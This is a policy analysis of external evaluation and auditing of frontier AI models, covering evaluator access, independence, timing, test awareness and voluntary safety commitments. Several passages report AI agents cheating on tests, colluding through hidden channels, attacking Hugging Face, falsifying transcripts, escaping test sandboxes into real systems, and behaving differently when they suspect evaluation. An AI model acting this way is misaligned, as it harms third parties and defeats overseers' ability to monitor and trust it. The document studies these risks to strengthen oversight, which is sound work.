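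A 2025 standard called AEF-1, associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, known weaknesses and the company's earlier test results. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

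AEF-1 usefully ties access to the claim being tested. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot insults its users needs much less access than one checking whether it hides its abilities. "Sufficient" is almost as vague as "appropriate", but with a shared standard, companies and evaluators would at least not have to negotiate every term from scratch, and evaluators could report which conditions a company had failed to meet.

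### Who received what

OpenAI and Anthropic have given outsiders the most access, but that access has varied widely between releases. In 2025, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first sabotage report (METR, 2025). In 2026, it received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The table lists these cases with others from 2025 and 2026.

| Release | Outside evaluator | What it received |
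|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | UK AISI | Prototypes of the safeguards, with inside information about them |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | UK AISI and US CAISI | Several early versions of the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | METR | Unredacted drafts of the sabotage report and other non-public evidence |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | The model, for less than a week |
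| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (2025) | METR | Nothing from the developer |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | METR | The unredacted report, a draft internal review of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | The final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK AISI | No access before release |

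In these cases, the government institutes learned most about safeguards, while METR learned most about companies' internal evidence. Access also depended on the evaluator. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month that Anthropic kept another model, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing.

Other developers appear much less often in METR's work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that took part in any of them. The only other models listed are DeepSeek's and the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which METR evaluated without the developers' involvement. METR says Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have joined it in broader pilots of risk assessment, and xAI has given it access to its models. The list doesn't cover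 what these companies gave other testers, but it is consistent with the uneven participation that Brundage and colleagues found.

Some of the most useful access in 2026 was to companies' internal systems, which the three access levels barely cover. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Testing a finished model could not have revealed them, even with full access to its weights.

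### Open weights and independent researchers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and inspect its activations. Independent researchers therefore have deeper access to DeepSeek-R1 than METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol. But they usually know less about how the developer trained and tested the model, and they can start evaluating it only after release, when the developer can no longer recall downloaded copies.

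An independent researcher studying a closed model usually has to test the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent her from running enough tests. She may also lose her account or be sued for sending the kind of prompts an attacker would.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Participants called for "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, which would protect them from lawsuits or account bans if they followed certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it.

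It can be hard to tell researchers from criminals because both may send the same prompts. A company could approve researchers in advance, but it would then be choosing its own critics. An independent body could approve them instead, or a legal safe harbour could protect anyone who reported a flaw responsibly and had not exploited it. Either would be better for researchers the company would rather keep out, though a safe harbour would give them no access beyond what the product already allows.

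### The case for limits

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and that white-box access might even let an attacker recover some of its weights. A malicious evaluator given a copy of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. The company's staff also have to arrange and supervise the access, often while preparing a launch.

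Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets can expect more such attempts.

Many of the remedies are routine in other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, with accounts that expire automatically and logs of what they do. They can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

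These risks justify caution about white-box access, especially if it means handing over weights. They are a much weaker reason for a company to withhold an account of how it ran its own tests, since it can remove dangerous details, such as information about specific pathogens, before sharing it.

### What contracts let companies block

OpenAI had to approve METR's public summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, as with other outside evaluations. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

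After OpenAI reviewed an earlier METR report, the public version left out some details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on LessWrong that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone. However, the redactions left readers with less evidence for checking those conclusions.

Anthropic had even more control over METR's review of part of its February 2026 risk report, because it could veto publication, but the review was still critical. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability the survey offered for the model being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic followed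 up with five employees who had at first given a different answer, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

METR found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low only because of other evidence, including months of public use without signs of such automation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

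This is good evidence that an evaluator working with a company's consent can criticise it. Publishing a finding that the company should not have released the model would be a harder test. METR is also in an unusually strong position, because it accepts no payment from AI companies for these assessments and raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. A small firm that depends on one developer's contracts would risk more by criticising that developer.

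Even METR depends on companies for access to unreleased models and for large amounts of free model use. A developer can influence an evaluator without threatening it, because both know that the developer can invite someone else next time.

Someone other than a company's management could choose the evaluators. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of its risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared. METR later reviewed two sections of the August report.

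Evaluators can at least publish the terms they worked under, as METR does. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), argues that readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. That is hard to do without knowing who could have blocked its publication.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

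About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, often less than an honest audit cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
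4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for one air pollutant, but when engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, that share fell by about 80 per cent, to between 5 and 6 per cent.

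Plants under the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

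### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face a similar temptation when a developer chooses and pays them. Gujarat's regulator could already remove the licence of an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules had not kept auditors honest, which is a reason to doubt that accreditation alone would keep AI auditors independent.

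Rechecking would be harder for AI because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is, whereas engineers could measure the same chimney again with the same instruments. A second team could still repeat a sample of the first team's tests if the company kept the same version of the model available. Duflo and colleagues mention another method from economic theory, in which someone secretly changes something to see whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could plant a backdoor in a test model and pay evaluators more if they found it.

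Random assignment would also need adapting, because very few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An independent body could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators, or rotate among them.

The greatest difference between auditing industrial plants in Gujarat and evaluating AI models is access. A plant auditor could take samples from the chimney or waste water, but an AI evaluator can see a closed model's internals only if the company or the law gives her access. Choosing evaluators independently would achieve little if developers could still refuse to show them anything important.

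### A common fund

Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

The cost would be modest. If ten companies each needed two limited audits a year, at $600,000 per audit (the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate), the fund would spend $12 million a year. That is about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Deeper audits would cost several times more, but the largest developers could still afford them.

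A common fund would make an evaluator's income depend less on satisfying any one client. That would matter most to commercial testing firms, since METR already takes no payment from developers but still depends on them for access. To come closer to the Gujarat system, the fund would need administrators whom developers could not dismiss, and who would choose the evaluators and pay others to recheck the evaluations. Contributors would also have to agree in advance to admit whoever the fund sent and to give up any veto over the findings.

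A developer that disliked these conditions could stay out of a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but the law would then need a threshold to decide which developers had to pay.

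## Whether evaluations arrive in time and stay valid

An independent evaluator with full access to a model can still finish too late to prevent harm, or finish in time and then find that the company has changed the model. Suppose a company starts training a model in January and releases it in June:

| Stage | Dates | How an evaluation can come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Training | January to March | The model learns to cheat, and later training teaches it to hide the habit |
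| Internal deployment | From April | Staff connect the model to company systems before any outsider has examined it |
| Outside testing | Three weeks in May | Testers find a serious flaw a few days before launch, when the company has little time to fix it |
| Release | 1 June | Customers run into a failure too rare to appear in the tests |
| Update | 20 June | The company adds tools or changes a filter, and the published results describe a version nobody uses |

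A compute threshold avoids most of these problems, because it does not depend on a test.

### The time before release

Some outside evaluators get no time with a model before its release, while others get more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had for less than a week. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. That left OpenAI six days to act on them before the launch.

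The EU's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. The AEF-1 standard advises that evaluators often need at least that long for a substantially new system. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, which just met the 20-day minimum. Less than a week falls far short, although a small update to a familiar model may need less work.

The time allowed for evaluation varied just as much in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR had four weeks to assess the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days. Anthropic gave AISI no time to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security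 Institute*.

With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, repeat tests that gave surprising results and fix faults in their own software. But the company may have to postpone its launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a four-week delay would have taken up more than a third of the time between the two releases. A level 2 audit takes months, and the company could easily replace the model before the audit ends. Auditors therefore have good reason to concentrate on a company's practices, which usually change more slowly than its products.

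### Rare failures

Rare failures are especially hard to find in a short testing window. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, testers have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs and about a 95 per cent chance in 30,000. A testing firm that can complete 1,200 runs a day would need 25 days to do 30,000, and in five days would have about a 45 per cent chance of seeing the failure.

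A short test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence about rare ones. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If customers used the model a million times a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 failures a day, and the first would very probably come within an hour of launch.

Testers can improve these odds if they correctly guess which situations are likely to cause trouble and concentrate on those. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use, which is getting harder to defend.

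### Tests that wear out

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and about 70 per cent on the standard one. Once several models reach the top score, a test can no longer show which is most capable.

Governments revise laws more slowly than AI systems master benchmarks. France asked for a new EU compute threshold in January 2025, and almost two years later it has not changed. ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible to solved, at least on the adapted setup, in eight months. Even if the European Commission had acted at once, the three months allowed for the Parliament and the Council to object would have taken up more than a third of that time. A legislature that replaced a compute threshold with a benchmark score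 might therefore have to revise the law more often.

Evaluators can replace an outdated benchmark without waiting for a legislature, so benchmarks are easier to keep current outside the law than in it. But evaluators still struggle to keep up with the models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the first rate, capabilities would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The title of The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* suggests that METR had a similar difficulty.

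### Results that expire

When a company changes a model, earlier results can go out of date even if the test is still good. AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date after about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 AISI found that a newer version could complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. No model had completed the harder range before, and the newer version did so in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a reader who relied on the earlier results would have underestimated the newer one.

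New software around an unchanged model can also alter a result. OpenAI notes that switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed the scores and running costs on the CORE-Bench benchmark. When METR expanded its task set and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated the models so that their scores would remain comparable.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For example, an auditor might find that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, on the assumption that the company doesn't change the filter, retrain the model or let it browse the web. If the company later adds browsing, the finding lapses even though nobody has shown that the filter now fails,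 so customers know they need new evidence.

Under this proposal, auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated tools would continuously monitor the product's settings and behaviour for changes.

It is hard to decide which changes to a model should invalidate an audit's findings. A company may adjust a model's instructions several times a week, and if every adjustment did, no findings would last long enough to be useful. If only a complete retraining did, customers would keep trusting findings about a product that had changed a great deal. Auditors would need a threshold for significant changes and a reliable way to learn when a company had crossed it.

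### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) presents findings from the institute's pre-release testing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), one finding was that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it might be in an evaluation.

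A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and its behaviour may not change. In the worst case, though, the model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test, and otherwise fails once in 10,000 runs. Testers could then see the failure only in the 4 per cent of runs where the model does not consider this. Their 30,000 runs would include about 1,200 of these, so their chance of seeing the failure would drop from 95 per cent to about 11 per cent. They would need 750,000 runs to get back to 95 per cent.

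A clean result could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 does not settle this, for the reason cheema gave.

Two studies from November 2026 tried to measure the change directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. When the researcher added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The researcher calls these results very tentative, and they come from one artificial environment.

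In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

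The two studies may be compatible, because the line added for Fable 5.2 also contained a clue to what the benchmark measured. If so, evaluators should worry less about whether a model recognises a test than about whether it can guess the test's purpose. They also can't assume that test results always make a model look better than it is, so they can't easily correct for test awareness by lowering every score.

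Models may also be most aware of being tested where a clean result would be most valuable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in scenarios such as resisting shutdown.

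When a model reasons that it is in a simulation, bad results lose less of their value as evidence than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

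Improved test results are harder to interpret. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR warned that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought traditional pre-release tests could not check for this, since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

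A company's own staff may use a model for weeks before its release, and some models are never released to the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers one such model, called Model 2. Mowshowitz recounts that it is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and that Anthropic planned to use it only internally. A rule requiring outside tests before release would not apply to it.

Companies can run their own checks earlier. Anthropic describes a review that takes place before internal deployment, and the same report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. For its pilot in early 2026, METR received access to the four companies' most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. This access addressed the right problem, but the assessment window closed in mid-March, and companies kept training new models.

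### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known example of harm during testing began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

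*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested the month before, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. An outside evaluation of the internal model just before its release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the damage happened while OpenAI was still measuring what its models could do.

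The attack later led to a lawsuit and questions from the EU, but outsiders began investigating it within weeks. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and METR published the report on 26 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

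The agreement with OpenAI restricted the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies. It also excluded two related events that the company had described at a security conference: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, the last day the investigators could examine.

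The report is still much more informative than a company's account alone would have been, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data. But it explains the agents' actions better than it explains why training produced agents that would take them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that an investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months. By then, a company may have trained another model in much the same way.

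### Accidents at outside testers

Third-party evaluators also had accidents that summer, two of which OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. At AISI, agents in a hacking exercise went beyond the simulated network they had permission to attack. AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, but had not explicitly told them how they could use it.

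The second accident happened at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cyber risks. Irregular had meant to keep its exercises offline but left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. A fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. One case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

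Evaluators often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so tests become more dangerous as models become more capable. Making tests safer takes time. After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic released new frontier models during the pause. A law that required an outside evaluation before every release would have to specify what happens when evaluators have to pause their work.

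### Would continuous monitoring close the gap?

One reply is that evaluation should continue after release. The Institute for Security and Technology would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Under staged deployment, a company might first release a model to 100 customers who each use it 100 times a day. They would complete 30,000 runs in three days, enough for a 95 per cent chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Only a few customers would face the risk, and they would be using the model for real work.

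This is a good answer to the problems of rare failures and frequent updates. In the incidents of July 2026, its success would have depended on how quickly the monitors worked. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days into AISI's evaluation, although the institute then contained the activity within about an hour. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours, so a monitor that alerted someone only the next morning would not have prevented it.

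Companies can review past activity on a large scale. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity. Such searches help companies discover what went wrong, but the January incident shows how long discovery can take.

Monitors also need reliable evidence of what an agent is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. In the OpenAI incident, agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. According to Greenblatt, the falsifications that the investigators saw were easily noticed tests, but a monitor that depends on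 transcripts would be much less useful if agents became better at altering them.

Evaluation during training could catch problems earlier. An evaluator who had examined OpenAI's training runs in May might have noticed the message boards two months before the attack. But a developer could use each discovery to train the behaviour away, and the model could learn to hide it instead. To guard against this, evaluators could keep some tests secret from the developer and out of training.

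Continuous evaluation would also require evaluators to have a lasting presence inside the company, which is closer to the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues did not yet consider feasible. Repeated authorisation would require someone with the power to refuse it, and under purely voluntary arrangements the company itself holds that power.

There are too few evaluators to follow every training run this way. Choosing which runs to follow before there is a model to test would again require information known in advance, such as planned compute.

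## Whether voluntary promises are kept

Continuous evaluation works only if a company keeps giving evaluators access, and under a voluntary arrangement the company can end that access at any time. AI developers have been making promises to governments since 2023, which is long enough to check how well they keep them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers with governments and one another, secure their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The other commitments covered marking AI-made images and sound, studying risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed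 in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and disagreed on the rest largely because the White House had worded the commitments loosely.

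The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI led with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). These were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. The other ten companies averaged about 41. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Companies have little reason to keep these rewards secret, since outsiders have to know about them to respond. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

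A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could guard its weights well without disclosing how. Some secrecy about security is also reasonable. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Other scoring rules also inflate the companies' scores. Companies that made no images or audio received all four points, out of 30, for marking such content. Apple earned four points in total. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

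Even these voluntary commitments had a threshold. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company whose models were no more powerful than GPT-4 could therefore have kept every promise about them without doing anything. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

It is harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments,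 explaining what they did to meet each one and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, including its thresholds for intolerable risk, before the next summit in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By METR's count in 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

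Some of those frameworks were late or incomplete. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish one until August.

Twelve out of 20 is a better result than most of the White House commitments achieved, probably because the promise was specific and had a date. But a company could keep the promise by publishing a vague document, since nobody had set a minimum standard. California has since required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the frameworks they publish now are not evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises.

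### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had proposed the idea and circulated the draft, so Meta largely wrote an accord that was meant to restrain it.

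Mascellino lists four commitments. Each company will:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

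The accord includes no penalties, though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. If so, a company could keep parts of the accord without changing what it does.

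At first the accord had no dates either. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the six companies on 3 December to agree on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives five. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will, in the White House's words, "aim to" have its board committee meet (quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

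A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, because there is no date for finishing an audit. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the companies have settled the standards the auditors will check them against. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so the first results could arrive in spring 2027. None of the five deadlines requires anyone to publish the results. Each company will hire its own auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

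The accord is public, but the government's framework for reviewing frontier models had not been released by September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a company has kept a promise they are not allowed to read.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a second set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text and signatories below come from the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

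| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone |
| Outside evaluation | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses each company's controls | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
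| Publication | No deadline for any | Models' capabilities, limits and known risks; evaluation findings that are not sensitive |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Paris Call promises more openness than the accord, but its promise on outside evaluation is very weak. Besides the condition in the table, developers need only support evaluations that are "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now gives outsiders no access could argue that it already complies. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is firmer. It covers models in training and internal deployment, and an outside tester could check whether the mechanisms work. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

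Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Amazon signed neither. No Chinese developer signed either one, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators the most access, as one would expect if companies mostly promise what they find easy to do.

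### Why a careful company pays alone

A company that delays a release to finish testing bears most of the cost, but most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose two developers are about to launch similar models, and four more weeks of testing would reduce the expected harm from each model by $300 million. Each developer would otherwise bear $60 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost business. If only one developer waits, the one that waits loses $200 million in sales and its rival gains $150 million. If both wait, neither takes the other's customers, and each loses only $50 million.

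The table shows one company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both launching on time:

| | Rival launches on time | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches on time | 0 | +150 |
| Company waits | −140 | +10 |

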